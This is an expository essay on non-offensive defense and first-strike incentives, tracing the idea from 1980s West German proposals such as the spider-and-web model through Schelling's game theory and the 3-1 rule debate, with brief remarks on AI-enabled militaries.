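# Non-Offensive Defense and First-Strike Incentives, from 1980s Europe to AI-Enabled Militaries

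## What non-offensive defense is and what it was meant to prevent

Non-offensive defense is a military posture strong enough to repel an attack but with little or no ability to invade or disarm another state. Peace researchers and military analysts, most of them West German, developed the idea in the late 1970s and the 1980s, when the armies of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other across a divided Germany. They asked whether a state could arm itself well enough to be safe without giving its rival reason to fear it. If it could, this would remove one of the more dangerous reasons for going to war in a crisis, a government's belief that it should attack before the other side does.

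Non-offensive defense has several other names. *Defense without aggression*, the introduction to a 1988 special section of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists "nonprovocative defense," "defensive defense" and "reasonable sufficiency" among them, and one West German group preferred "confidence-building defense." The Danish peace researcher Bjørn Møller, who says he coined "non-offensive defense," regards nearly all such terms as names for one concept. In *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning*, he defines it in the absolute sense as a goal, which is a posture and strategy with sufficient defensive capability and no offensive capability. In the relative sense, it is a process in which a state strengthens its defenses while weakening its means of attack.

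Hardly any state with a large army would meet the absolute definition. The relative definition is easier to apply, since a government that gives up its river-crossing equipment and spends the money on minefields has made its forces less offensive, whatever else it keeps. It is also easier to abuse, because a government can claim to be making this shift while keeping most of its capacity to invade.

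### Posture and weapon

"Posture" means a state's forces as a whole, including its weapons and how it organizes, supplies, deploys and intends to use them. Advocates of non-offensive defense deny that it is a theory about weapons, though critics have often read it as one in which tanks are offensive, antitank missiles are defensive, and a peaceable state buys only the missiles. "There is no such thing as a defensive weapon," Møller writes, noting that an invading army needs antitank and air-defense weapons too. Armor can likewise be part of a defensive posture. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher 1988) describes a plan for West Germany that included armored shock troops, but calls it "unambiguously defensive" because the armor would depend on a network of infantry, depots and communications that stopped at the border.

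The test therefore applies to what an army as a whole could do. According to Møller, an offensive strategy takes the war to the enemy, while a defensive one only repulses the attack and restores the situation that existed before it. Whether an army could carry a war abroad depends on its fuel supply, bridging units and mobile air defense as well as its guns. Defenders may still ambush an invader and counterattack on their own soil, but most of the designs give up the deep counterattack, which enters or strikes the invader's territory.

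Whether an army counts as offensive also depends on geography. Møller's example is Vietnam, which had the means to attack Cambodia but not China, so its army was offensive toward one neighbor and defensive toward the other. A large invasion in Central Europe required heavy armor, but elsewhere a much lighter force might be enough to overrun a neighbor. Size is a harder problem, because a large country needs long-range transport just to move its army around its own territory, and it can use the same transport to invade a small neighbor. Møller concedes that non-offensive defense does not fully solve this problem, and that small states beside large ones would still need allies or some system of collective security.

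### The dangers it addresses

Non-offensive defense is a response to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn, and all of them may end up less secure than they began. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. The European missile dispute of the late 1970s is an example. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified American papers on the dispute, Soviet defense officials seem to have thought their new SS-20 missile was modernizing an older generation, while NATO governments saw a growing threat and responded with missiles that Moscow considered an escalation.

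Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones and whether attack or defense has the military advantage. The dilemma is worst when states cannot tell the difference and attack has the advantage, because even states content with what they have will then behave aggressively. It almost disappears when the difference is clear and defense has the advantage. Non-offensive defense is an attempt to create these safer conditions with forces that are visibly defensive and good at defending.

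John Mearsheimer and other "offensive realists" argue that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, and that most weapons can be used for either attack or defense. Few would dispute that the security dilemma explains only conflicts between states that would prefer to be left alone, which Nazi Germany was not. Reassurance does not stop a government that wants conquest, so non-offensive defense is useful against such a government only if it can defend the country from attack.

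A security dilemma can last for decades without a war. The particular danger that the advocates had in mind was the first-strike incentive, the gain a state expects from attacking before its rival does, compared with waiting. In *Striking First*, a RAND Corporation study of 2006, Karl Mueller and colleagues separate two kinds of attack that governments often run together:

- A state launches a **pre-emptive attack** because it believes that the other side is about to attack, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967.
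- A state starts a **preventive war** because it expects the balance of forces to be worse later, as the United States and its partners did against Iraq in 2003.

Pre-emption is a matter of days or hours, while prevention is often a matter of years. According to the study, the temptation to attack in both cases grows with the advantage a state expects from going first and with its certainty that the enemy will otherwise attack.

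Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. Two nuclear powers have it if each could still retaliate after the worst attack the other could make. Two air forces lack it if they park their planes on open runways within easy reach of each other. In the 2024 book *Ukraine*, which revives non-offensive defense for that country, Unterseher argues that neighbors have no motive for preventive war if a country's defense is efficient, hard to cripple, unthreatening to them and likely to stay that way. If the defense also lacks the means to hit their key positions suddenly and massively, they are under no pressure to strike first in a crisis.

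Mueller and colleagues call pre-emptive attacks "quite rare," and they note that Israel decided against pre-empting Egypt in October 1973 because the political drawbacks outweighed a considerable military advantage. Military posture is thus only one of the things a cabinet weighs when deciding whether to strike first. Pre-emptive war was still a worry in Europe around 1980 because a single one could have become nuclear.

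### Europe around 1980

The Warsaw Pact's plans gave some grounds for that worry. The CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977) concluded that Soviet doctrine called for a general offensive as early as possible once fighting had started or appeared inevitable. The 58 divisions already in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia could begin it before 28 more arrived from the western Soviet Union. The aim was to overrun West Germany, the Benelux countries and Denmark in about two weeks. After the Cold War, Heuser's *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s* (1993) found the same outlook in the East German archives, which described exercises for an offensive that would reach the Channel in a few days.

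The CIA analysts had no evidence that the Soviets planned an unprovoked surprise attack. They thought Soviet planners wanted to build up forces quickly partly because a slow buildup could invite NATO to strike first. But even a fast buildup meant calling up well over a million reservists, which European nations had traditionally regarded as close to a declaration of war, and the planners intended to wait until war seemed highly probable. In a severe enough crisis, each alliance would therefore have seen the other make preparations that suited an attack as well as a defense, and the Soviet plan would have favored attacking early.

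NATO's forces also gave the East reason to worry. On 12 December 1979 the alliance's ministers decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe. In its communiqué, NATO (1979) justified the decision by citing the accuracy, mobility and range of the SS-20, and coupled it with an offer of arms-control talks. Both types of American missile could reach Soviet territory. NATO was also turning to deep strike, meaning attacks on forces and bases far behind the front, which Unterseher regards as provocative in itself.

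The missile decision set off mass demonstrations in Western Europe and turned long-standing doubts about NATO's posture into proposals for completely rebuilding Western defense, if necessary without waiting for Moscow. According to Unterseher, these proposals were meant to reduce the importance of nuclear weapons, avoid provocation, and deter an attack reliably at an affordable cost. Møller, himself an advocate, later saw a flaw in the unilateral proposals, which were directed at NATO, the more defensively minded of the two alliances, when a change in the Soviet posture would have helped most. Such a change became a prospect only under Mikhail Gorbachev, after 1985.

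Soviet leaders might not have recognized a defensive posture if they had faced one. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* describes files from the Stasi, East Germany's security service, whose spies obtained NATO's war plans, including the 1981 plan of an American army corps in Germany. East German and Soviet leaders knew from this material that NATO's strategy was defensive, but they acted on the assumption that it was a cover for a surprise nuclear strike. Their fear peaked in November 1983 during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Advocates of non-offensive defense can reply that the plans were defensive but the forces were not, and that a cautious general staff judges by what the other side could do. The historians who published the files attribute the Warsaw Pact's offensive strategy more to ideology than to practical need. If they are right, a change in Western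 posture could have achieved less.

### Common security and the originators

The political principle behind non-offensive defense was common security, the idea that adversaries can be secure only together. It came from the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, known as the Palme Commission after its chairman, the Swedish politician Olof Palme. The commission's report, adopted on 25 April 1982 and published as *Common Security*, said that states "can no longer seek security at each other's expense." *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described the term as new to the debate.

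An entry in *The Asia-Pacific Security Lexicon*, *Common Security* (2007), lists the six propositions on which they built it:

- All nations have a legitimate right to security.
- Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between them.
- National policy requires restraint.
- Military superiority cannot bring security.
- Common security requires cuts in armaments and limits on their quality.
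- Governments should not make arms talks depend on other political events.

The West German politician Egon Bahr, a member of the commission, has claimed credit for the term. The commissioners were especially worried about "inadvertent" war, meaning war that starts because one state's defensive preparations look offensive to its rivals.

Common security leaves open what kind of army a state should have. Møller describes non-offensive defense as its military side, a national defense that takes the adversary's security into account by posing no threat to him. He insists that this requires no altruism, because a government that pursues its own interest sensibly will consider how its rival will respond and avoid steps likely to provoke a response that leaves it worse off. He disagrees with the commission about nuclear weapons. The commissioners wanted common security to replace deterrence, but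 Møller thinks nobody can abolish deterrence. He reads the principle as support for a stable nuclear balance at the lowest possible numbers, alongside conventional defenses good enough that states feel safe without nuclear weapons of their own.

A few people did most of the early work. Horst Afheldt, the West German whom Unterseher calls the school's guiding spirit, proposed a defense by small, dispersed infantry teams in 1976. He later offered a rule adapted from Kant, that a country should arm only in a way that could serve as a principle for everyone's armament. The Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS), a group of serving soldiers, politicians, and scientific and military experts chaired by Unterseher, began systematic work in 1979–80 and added mobile armored units to Afheldt's network. Anders Boserup, a Dane, wrote on mutual defensive superiority, a balance in which each side's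 defense is stronger than the other side's attack, in *The Foundations of Defensive Defence* (1990), which he edited with Robert Neild. He had earlier written on nonviolent resistance, as Martin notes in *Social Defence, Social Change* (1993). Møller supplied the definitions above and in 1993 founded a network to take the idea beyond Europe.

### AI-enabled militaries and the points in dispute

An AI-enabled military uses AI to find targets and plan operations, and it fields autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Software updates can also change the behavior of much of its equipment. This poses a problem for the designs of the 1980s, which tied forces to home ground by physical means such as fixed depots and buried cables. Conversion, or turning a defensive force into one able to attack, then meant acquiring trucks, bridges and fuel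 stocks, which takes time and which a rival can observe, whereas a rival cannot observe a software update from outside.

Advocates of non-offensive defense hold that a state can be both hard to invade and unthreatening to its neighbors, and that in a crisis between two such states, neither would have a reason to shoot first. Military critics answer that a defender who cannot strike deep into enemy territory lets the invader choose when and where to fight and keep the fighting off his own soil. A newer objection is that AI makes the posture impossible or useless, even if it made sense in 1985.

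Much of this disagreement depends on questions that evidence can help settle. Can a defense without deep counterattack stop a determined invasion? Has any state made its rival less afraid by restructuring its own forces for defense? How quickly could a government turn defensive autonomous systems to attack, and could outsiders check that it had not?

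## The argument that defense-only forces remove the reason to strike first

Horst Afheldt took his argument from nuclear strategy, whose theorists held that two powers are safest when neither can destroy the other's means of retaliating. He applied this to conventional forces, arguing that they should be so unmistakably defensive that an adversary has no motive to pre-empt, and that they should offer no targets worth striking first.

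Advocates call the rule about targets the no-target principle. The defender divides the army into very small units and spreads them evenly over the country, so that an attacker has nothing worth hitting in a surprise strike, especially a nuclear one. Møller considers the rule against provocation more important, and the rest of the school started from that rule.

Fischer (1990), in *Lessons from Munich and Sarajevo*, expressed a similar idea as two messages for a potential adversary: aggression cannot succeed, and he has nothing to fear if he does not attack. His title refers to two ways that wars start. At Munich in 1938, Britain gave way to Hitler, which encouraged him. After the assassination at Sarajevo in 1914, governments that believed in a quick, decisive opening blow turned a local crisis into a European war. Fischer thought that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had learned from Munich but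 ignored Sarajevo, so their threats of escalation might deter a deliberate aggressor but would not prevent an accidental war. He added that an invader has a reason to withdraw if the defender will stop at his own border, but not if the defender plans to pursue him and strike deep, because withdrawing would then invite defeat.

### When striking first pays

Governments can go to war even when none of them wants to, because each fears being attacked first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen even to two rational opponents who understood their predicament. He gave the example of an armed householder who finds an armed burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other will, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

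A stripped-down version of Schelling's model needs three quantities. Attacking first would cost a government *a*, counting casualties, money and lost allies. Being struck first would cost it *b*. The government puts the chance that its rival will attack at *p*. If it attacks, it pays *a*. If it waits, it pays *b* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so waiting costs *pb* on average. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

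*p* > *a*/*b*

Suppose that *a* is 20 and *b* is 100. (These numbers are illustrative, and no general staff could measure the real ones.) The threshold is then 20%, so a government that put the chance of attack at 25% would strike, even though it thought its rival would probably not attack. If *a* is 60 and *b* is 50, the threshold is 120%. No probability can exceed 100%, so the government would not gain by striking first, however certain it was of an attack.

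Afheldt's principles change both *a* and *b*. If a country gives up the means to hit its neighbor suddenly and hard, the neighbor's *b* falls. If it also disperses its forces and defends itself well, the neighbor's *a* rises, because a first strike destroys little and leads into a long fight. With these numbers, halving *b* raises the threshold from 20% to 40%, and tripling *a* raises it to 60%. Only the two changes together raise it above 100%, so that it can't be met. The restrained country is also less tempted to attack, since it could achieve little by striking first and would lose less by waiting.

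Advocates disagreed about how to reduce *b*. Galtung (1984), in *Transarmament*, wanted states to rely on weapons whose range and area of destruction are so limited that they are essentially useful only on the owner's territory. Møller would instead judge the army as a whole. Range is fairly easy to observe, but short-range guns can still threaten a capital near the border, as North Korea's threaten Seoul.

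Fischer's example of a force that invited attack is the Egyptian air force of 1967. President Nasser had expected it to make Egypt safer, but Israel feared the planes so much that it destroyed them in a surprise attack when tension rose. In the model's terms, the air force made *b* high for Israel, and *a* was low because most of the planes stood in the open on their airfields. Egypt had also moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, so the air force was at most one of the causes of the attack.

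Schelling's full model gives each side some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. He looked for a spiral in which each side's fear of the other's fear would keep raising the danger, but did not find one in the basic game. With the payoffs he chose, neither side decided to attack when each had a 20% chance of attacking irrationally. When one side's chance was 80%, both attacked, even though the other side was less likely to attack irrationally. The probability of attack stayed at its initial level unless it was above 50%, in which case it jumped to certainty. If governments behave like this, a change of military posture matters only when it raises that threshold above the probability of attack they fear.

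When Schelling allowed for warning systems that make mistakes, he found that a spiral could appear. A government that treats a signal as an attack on little evidence is harder to surprise but has more false alarms. As it grows more afraid, it will usually act on weaker evidence, which makes it more dangerous to its rival and gives the rival reason to do the same. Forces that can survive a first strike weaken this spiral because their commanders can wait until they are sure.

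Schelling (1980) comes close to Afheldt's conclusion in a worked case from *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes the paper as a chapter. In this case, one side has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally. If its opponent could gain from a surprise attack, the opponent strikes first and war is certain. If the opponent could gain nothing from surprise, it waits, and both sides do better on average. Schelling concluded that a state in the opponent's position should visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

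Applying reasoning about missiles to armies is still a large step. Schelling thought the missile submarine was a reassuring weapon because it could destroy cities in retaliation and was very hard to destroy. Such a weapon deters by threatening punishment, so it only has to survive. To Schelling, 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival. Infantry teams must also stop the invasion that follows a surprise strike, and they can do that only if enough of them survive.

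### Mutual defensive superiority

Anders Boserup's condition for stability deals with how much defense is enough. According to Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, a review of the *Bulletin* articles of 1988, he argued that stability has little to do with parity between two armies. It depends more on a certain imbalance, in which both sides are stronger in defense than in attack. If D is the strength of a country's defense and O the strength of its offense, countries A and B have mutual defensive superiority when

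D_A > O_B and D_B > O_A

A surprise attack weakens the defense before the main battle begins. If it destroys a share *s* of A's defense, what remains is (1 − *s*) × D_A, and this has to be greater than O_B. A's defense therefore holds as long as

*s* < 1 − O_B/D_A

The table applies this to invented figures, on a scale where 100 of attack exactly matches 100 of defense.

| Forces | A's defense against B's attack | Share A can lose to surprise | B's defense against A's attack | Share B can lose to surprise |
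|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at parity | 100 against 100 | None | 100 against 100 | None |
| Both specialized for defense | 120 against 80 | Up to a third | 120 against 80 | Up to a third |
| Only A specialized | 120 against 100 | Up to a sixth | 100 against 80 | Up to a fifth |

At parity, a country that loses any of its forces to a surprise attack can no longer hold, so each country has reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. If both have moved resources from attack to defense, each can lose up to a third of its defense and still hold. If only country A makes this shift, both are still safer than at parity, and country B gains slightly more than A does. The no-target principle also helps by keeping *s*, the loss to surprise, small.

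Boserup found that neither alliance met the condition in 1988, since both had forces better suited to rapid, deep attack. The estimates he collected varied widely in their totals but largely agreed on relative strength, including an overwhelming Soviet lead in tanks. Even good counts would not have been enough to calculate a margin, because the same tank contributes to both D and O. How much it contributes to each depends on terrain, supply and training, which advocates expected to favor the defender.

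### Why defense might cost less than attack

Two equally rich countries that don't trust each other can both be secure in this way only if defense is cheaper than the attack it has to stop. If attack were cheaper, the side that put its money into attack could overwhelm the other. Advocates of non-offensive defense therefore rely heavily on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who called defense the stronger form of war. Unterseher quotes Boserup's explanation that defense is stronger because an attacker has only the forces he can bring with him, while a defender has mobile forces and everything fixed in the ground, including rivers, mountains, and any ditches and ramparts he has built.

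A defender also has shorter supply lines. It can store fuel and ammunition in scattered depots before the war, while an invader has to bring them along roads that the defender knows and may have mined. The defender's troops train on the ground where they will fight, and they can usually count on help from local people. They can also spread out more than an attacker can and let local commanders make their own decisions, so losing a headquarters does less damage.

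A defensive army saves the most money by not buying expensive equipment meant for attack. It does not need ships and aircraft to carry troops abroad, and it needs less of the armor and mobile air defense that protect troops advancing under fire. It can also do without most long-range weapons and the reconnaissance and command systems that guide them. How much of this equipment a particular army could give up depended on its design. Advocates wanted to spend the savings on more defense. They also expected microelectronics to help defenders more than attackers, because small guided missiles could replace tanks and aircraft in defense but not in an invasion.

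Unterseher illustrates the home advantage with the Battle of Britain in 1940. The Royal Air Force had about 550 modern single-seat fighters, against more than 700 on the German side. British commanders could locate the raids using radar and ground observers, and their fighters could stay in the fight longer because they had less far to fly. A British pilot who bailed out could soon fly again, while a German one was usually lost to his unit. This mattered because pilots were Britain's scarcest resource. Britain also had bombers, so it was hardly a model of non-offensive defense, but none of these advantages depended on them.

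Fischer compared defense budgets to judge the cost of a whole defensive posture. Europe's neutral countries spent 2.5% of their national product on defense and NATO's non-nuclear members 3.3%, while every nuclear power spent considerably more. He also pointed out that Sweden and Switzerland, which kept strong militias and refused to fight abroad, had stayed out of war since Napoleon's time. The comparison is weak because the neutrals were not on the main invasion route through Germany, so their budgets give little evidence of what defending that route would have cost. Neutrality and a lack of offensive forces also failed to protect Norway and the Netherlands in 1940, though Fischer could answer that both were poorly defended.

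### The dispute over the three-to-one rule

Soldiers have a rule of thumb that a prepared defender can stop a breakthrough with a third of the attacker's strength. If the rule holds for whole wars, non-offensive defense lets a state protect itself with a much smaller force than its attacker's.

American analysts disputed the 3-1 rule in the 1980s. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), Mearsheimer relied on it when he assessed the balance in Europe, and Joshua Epstein attacked it with historical data that Trevor Dupuy had collected. Mearsheimer questioned the data, Dupuy defended them, and the editors of *International Security* then stopped the exchange. Mearsheimer was arguing that NATO's existing forces, which had plenty of tanks, had good prospects. If defenders do have a large natural advantage, an ordinary army has it too, and advocates of non-offensive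 defense still have to show that specializing in defense increases it.

A RAND study later explained how the rule could be right in one place and wrong in another. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, began with the Lanchester square law, a simple model of combat in which each side's losses per hour depend on the number of enemy shooters. He used it because it was easy to work with and did not think it generally true. If A is the number of attackers and D the number of defenders,

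attackers lost per hour = *k* × D

defenders lost per hour = *m* × A

The battle is even when both sides shrink at the same percentage rate, which happens when (A/D)² = *k*/*m*. For three attackers to be an even match for one defender, each defender must kill at nine times the rate of each attacker (*k* = 9*m*), which is possible only with good cover and an enemy in the open.

The law is also an argument against dispersal, because if strength grows with the square of numbers, a concentrated force should destroy a scattered one piece by piece. Advocates answered that a defender can scatter troops and still concentrate their fire, since missiles from many hidden positions can hit the same column. Coordinating that fire depends on communications that keep working under attack.

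Davis's main finding was that even if the 3:1 rule holds in each sector of a front, it does not hold for the front as a whole, because the attacker chooses where to concentrate his forces. Suppose a defender spreads ten divisions evenly over ten sectors. An attacker with fifteen can put nine into three sectors, where he outnumbers the defender three to one, and use the other six to pin down the rest of the front. Davis put the break-even ratio of attackers to defenders for a theater like Central Europe at about 1.5 to 1. He found that it may be 0.8 or 0.9 to 1 in mobile combat where the defender has no particular advantage, which means the attacker may break even with a smaller army.

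If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, a defender with an army of equal size could lose two thirds of it to a surprise attack and still hold. If the attacker needs 1.5 to 1, the defender could lose a third, the same margin as the specialized forces in the table. In open mobile combat he would have no margin. These figures are rough because Davis's model leaves out air power and long-range fire, but they suggest that a network of infantry needs a way to move reserves to threatened sectors. Davis also noted that a defender who can break off a battle, regroup and fight again suffers less when the attacker concentrates his forces.

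Defenders have also had an edge historically, though a smaller one than the three-to-one rule implies. The Dupuy Institute's data on 672 division-level battles between 1904 and 1991 show a clear relation between force ratios and outcomes, but its researchers know of no historical evidence for the US Army's version of the rule. In the institute's Second World War cases, attackers with less than half the defender's strength won 22% of the time, though there were only nine such battles, and those with between half and equal strength won 30%. Commanders also choose their battles, and those who attack while outnumbered often have another advantage, such as surprise. Still, defenders who were not outnumbered lost more than a quarter of these battles, which is a poor record for a country that plans to rely on defense alone.

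Battles between divisions do not show whether a national defense would hold. German operations researchers used simulations to study that question in the 1980s under the name "defense efficiency hypothesis," the subject of a chapter in Boserup and Neild.

### Wars that the argument does not cover

The first-strike model deals with fear of an attack that may come soon. A government tempted by preventive war will find a neighbor's defense-only army reassuring only if it expects the army to stay that way, which is why Unterseher made durability one of his conditions. The government may also worry about changes that military posture hardly affects, such as the neighbor's economic growth or a new alliance. Building a strong defense may also create a motive for preventive war, since a government that wants a neighbor's territory has reason to attack before the defense is finished.

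The argument does not apply to a determined aggressor. If a government expects to gain more from conquest than it will lose in the war, *a* is negative, and attacking is worthwhile even when *p* is zero. Unterseher's plan for Ukraine assumes an adversary of this kind. He calls Russian expansionism "systemic" and does not expect Moscow to give up its aims because Ukraine looks harmless. He says most wars begin with the expectation that the fighting will be short, with few losses, and he hopes a specialized defense will undermine that expectation. He writes that Vladimir Putin expected to succeed in Ukraine within days.

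Differences in size cause problems even among states with no wish for conquest. The country in the table with an attack strength of 80 and a defense strength of 120 could not stop a neighbor ten times as large that had specialized in the same proportion, because the neighbor would have an attack strength of 800. To satisfy the inequality, the large country would have to cut its attack strength below 120, a tenth of its own defense strength, and few large countries with other borders to guard would accept that.

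The design of the forces can reduce the problem. Møller gives the example of a Russian army that depends on depots at home, and so could move faster in Russia than in Estonia. But small states would still need outside help, which conflicts with non-offensive defense because allies who come to the rescue need forces that can fight far from home. If the invader has already taken ground, they have to attack him there, where he now has many of the defender's advantages. Møller proposes dividing the offensive forces among several countries, so that one supplies the strike aircraft and another the transport, and none could invade anyone alone. However, a single reluctant member could then hold up a rescue.

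### Unilateral, negotiated and step-by-step adoption

Some advocates urged governments to restructure at once, whatever the rival did. They thought a defensive posture was the most effective one anyway, and they expected it to remove the rival's reason to pre-empt even if the rival changed nothing. The third row of the table partly supports them, since both countries gain a margin when only A restructures. But B might use its new safety to build up its attack, and an attack of 120 would eliminate A's margin. Unilateral restructuring is therefore safest when defense is much cheaper than attack, or when the rival would be glad to spend less.

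The Cato Institute (2025) makes a new version of the case for a one-sided change of posture in Europe. It proposes that a European-led NATO adopt a defensive doctrine and defense in depth to deter Russia without American conventional forces.

Advocates were skeptical of negotiated arms control because it aimed at balance. A balance is hard to define between armies with different weapons and allies, and governments tend to compare their own standing forces with everything the rival could mobilize. Even parity would not make them safe, since a surprise attack could still defeat an equal army. Parity also allows larger forces than necessary, because a well-prepared defender can manage with less. Schelling had pointed out that two governments might both gain by agreeing to wait for better evidence before responding to a warning, but neither could see what instructions the other had given its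 commanders. He thought they might have to limit the forces themselves instead, and suggested an agreement to build forces that could not launch a surprise attack.

Many advocates came to prefer a step-by-step approach, in which a government makes a limited, unconditional cut, invites its rival to respond in kind, and promises to go further if it does. Each step carries little risk, and the first cut need not wait for a treaty. Boserup argued in September 1988 that unilateral moves and negotiations could reinforce each other once the process had started. That December, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops, remove 10,000 tanks from Europe, and withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units from the front line.

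A rival has to recognize such a step before he can respond to it. Henry Kissinger said of Gorbachev's announcement that "nobody really knows what that means," since a tank can be used for attack or defense. Fischer replied that the existence of gray does not abolish the difference between light and dark. His reply is fair but limited. It applies well to the river-crossing units, because an army that stays at home has much less use for them.

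Stephen Flanagan of the Pentagon's National Defense University accepted that non-offensive defense might be a valid response to the Soviet leaders of 1988, but asked what would happen if the Soviet Union went back to its earlier conduct. The Science for Peace reviewer answered that Moscow would need longer to rebuild its offensive forces than NATO would need to adjust its defenses. That was a reasonable assumption for tanks and bridging units, but it holds only where conversion to offensive forces is slow enough for the other side to notice and respond.

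## How a defense-only force is designed, from 1980s Germany to drone networks

The Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS) produced the most detailed plan of the 1980s for a defense-only army in West Germany, the spider-and-web model. The web was a fixed network of infantry, and the spiders were mobile armored units that depended on it.

### The web and the spiders

The web would have had 450 infantry battalions with about 300,000 soldiers, all West German. West Germany would also have supplied 70 of the 150 mobile battalions, and its NATO allies the other 80. The mobile forces would have had about 200,000 soldiers, including their artillery and supply troops. Grin and Unterseher put the West German total at 800,000, including reserves and the troops guarding rear areas. That was about 200,000 fewer than in the wartime plans then in place. Grin and Unterseher expected better tactics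 and heavier use of reservists to make up the difference.

*After Conventional Cuts* (Conetta and Knight, 1990) describes how the SAS meant to arrange these forces. A belt of sensors and mines 14 kilometers deep would run along the border with East Germany. Behind it, the web would extend for up to 72 kilometers. A third of the infantry battalions, all active-duty, would hold the front half of the web, and the other two thirds would hold the back half. Three quarters of the soldiers in the back half would be reservists from the surrounding region who could reach their positions within a day, so half of the web's soldiers would be civilians in peacetime.

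A battalion in the front half would cover 144 square kilometers, with about five soldiers per square kilometer. They would fight in small teams, each with several fortified positions to move between, so that an attacker would face more possible targets than he could deal with. Their weapons would include mortars, minefields covered by automatic large-caliber bazookas, and fiber-optic combat drones.

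In 1988 the plan provided for 1,350 launchers of antitank drones, which seemed more exotic then than they do now. A fiber-optic drone unreels a thin cable that carries pictures to the operator and steering commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukrainian and Russian troops now fly such drones on up to 20 kilometers of cable, according to Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth.

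There were three kinds of spiders. Armored shock troops would counterattack on open ground, infantry in light armored vehicles would fight in covered terrain, and antitank cavalry would screen the other units and hold ground for short periods. Most of the cavalry would wait near the border and most of the tanks farther back, but all three kinds would normally stay inside the web.

### An armored attack, step by step

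The SAS designed the model to stop a blitzkrieg, a very rapid armored offensive, which it considered the hardest kind of attack to deal with. Such an offensive depends on momentum. The defender can reduce the size of the attacking force or its speed, or can change the situation faster than the enemy commander is able to respond. The web was there mainly to take away speed. An attack would have gone roughly as follows:

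1. The invader enters the belt of sensors and mines. The sensors raise the alarm and direct artillery and mortar fire onto vehicles that the mines have slowed. Some cavalry squadrons may begin to engage.
2. The surviving columns reach the web, where infantry teams locate them precisely, call in more fire and block roads with new obstacles. Scattered units make little headway here, so the invader has to concentrate on a few routes and reveal where his main attack is going.
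3. The mobile battalions gather near those routes and hit the columns in the flank, in short attacks that grow more frequent as the invader advances. Because the web becomes denser with depth, the columns run into a bottleneck. Web infantry provides much of the force that blocks the way ahead, which leaves the tanks free.
4. Once the columns have stalled, the armored shock troops turn their flank or surround them.

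SAS analysts calculated in 1988 that this design would defeat any likely Warsaw Pact attack within 35 to 45 kilometers of the border. Conetta and Knight, who favored the plan, admitted that proving it would take many field trials and simulations. They cite a 1985 computer study in which SAS-style infantry, fighting without mobile units, wore down three successive Soviet regiments before they got 80 kilometers into the country. A cavalry unit with strong artillery support but no web did the same within 20 kilometers. The infantry alone needed almost the entire depth of the defended zone, which suggests that the mobile forces were essential. Neither run tested the two together, although the case for the model depends on their being stronger together.

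Critics of infantry-based defenses thought that Soviet artillery could simply blast a corridor through them. Conetta and Knight answered with an estimate of how much ammunition that would take. According to Soviet artillery tables, an ordinary battalion dug in over 7 square kilometers would lose 3% of its strength for every 100 tons of shells. A web battalion would occupy about 20 times that area. If its losses fell in proportion, they would be about 0.15% per 100 tons, but Conetta and Knight cautiously assumed 0.7%. They also assumed that a battalion trained to fight in scattered teams would keep going until it had lost half its soldiers. The attacker would then need

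100 tons × (50% / 0.7%) ≈ 7,100 tons

for each battalion. Three battalions would hold a sector 12 kilometers wide and 36 deep, so clearing it would take about 21,000 tons. That was most of the artillery ammunition available to a Soviet army, and it would eliminate less than 1% of the defending force.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 0.7%. It also assumes that most artillery fire hits empty ground, which is why dispersal helps so much. A drone that locates each position before striking wastes far less ammunition on empty ground. Against such drones, dispersal protects a team less, so the team has to rely more on concealment and decoys, which were also part of the SAS plan.

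Conetta and Knight were more concerned about an infantry assault under artillery cover. Soviet infantry could land by helicopter or arrive in armored vehicles, then pin down the web teams so the tanks could get through. The defenders' best response was to stay hidden, call in fire on the attacking infantry, and join the fight when the mobile units arrived. Even a successful assault would slow the offensive and give the defender time to bring up more forces.

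### Why the spiders cannot leave the web

The mobile battalions would draw fuel and ammunition from many small, camouflaged depots in the web, so they would not need long supply columns. An underground cable network would carry their messages, and the web infantry would give them most of their information about the enemy. The web would also hide and protect them with obstacles, electronic jamming and decoys that imitate a moving motorized column. A tank battalion that crossed into East Germany would lose all of this support.

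A Soviet general would still have seen a heavily armed force. If every mobile unit in West Germany had followed the SAS design, they and the web together would have had 2,350 tanks, 5,000 artillery pieces and heavy mortars, and 650 antitank helicopters. To be reassured, he would have had to disregard the number of tanks and confirm that the army lacked the trucks and mobile communications for a long advance.

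The allies provided more than half of the mobile battalions and had their own supply systems, so unless they reorganized too, the most mobile part of the force could still have left the web. Conetta and Knight wanted the American army to give its brigades more independence and rely on West German infantry for part of its supply and support. They calculated that 100 web battalions in the two American corps sectors would allow at least a third of the American mechanized force there to go home.

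The web had a clearer advantage in a crisis. NATO commanders planned to move their mechanized battalions 50 kilometers or more eastward when tension rose, which could look like the start of an attack. Political leaders would have had to choose between leaving the defense unready and making war more likely. Mobilizing the web would have carried much less risk, since its reservists would only be walking to positions near their homes. Once in place, the web would also have made it less urgent to move the mechanized battalions.

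### Other designs of the 1980s
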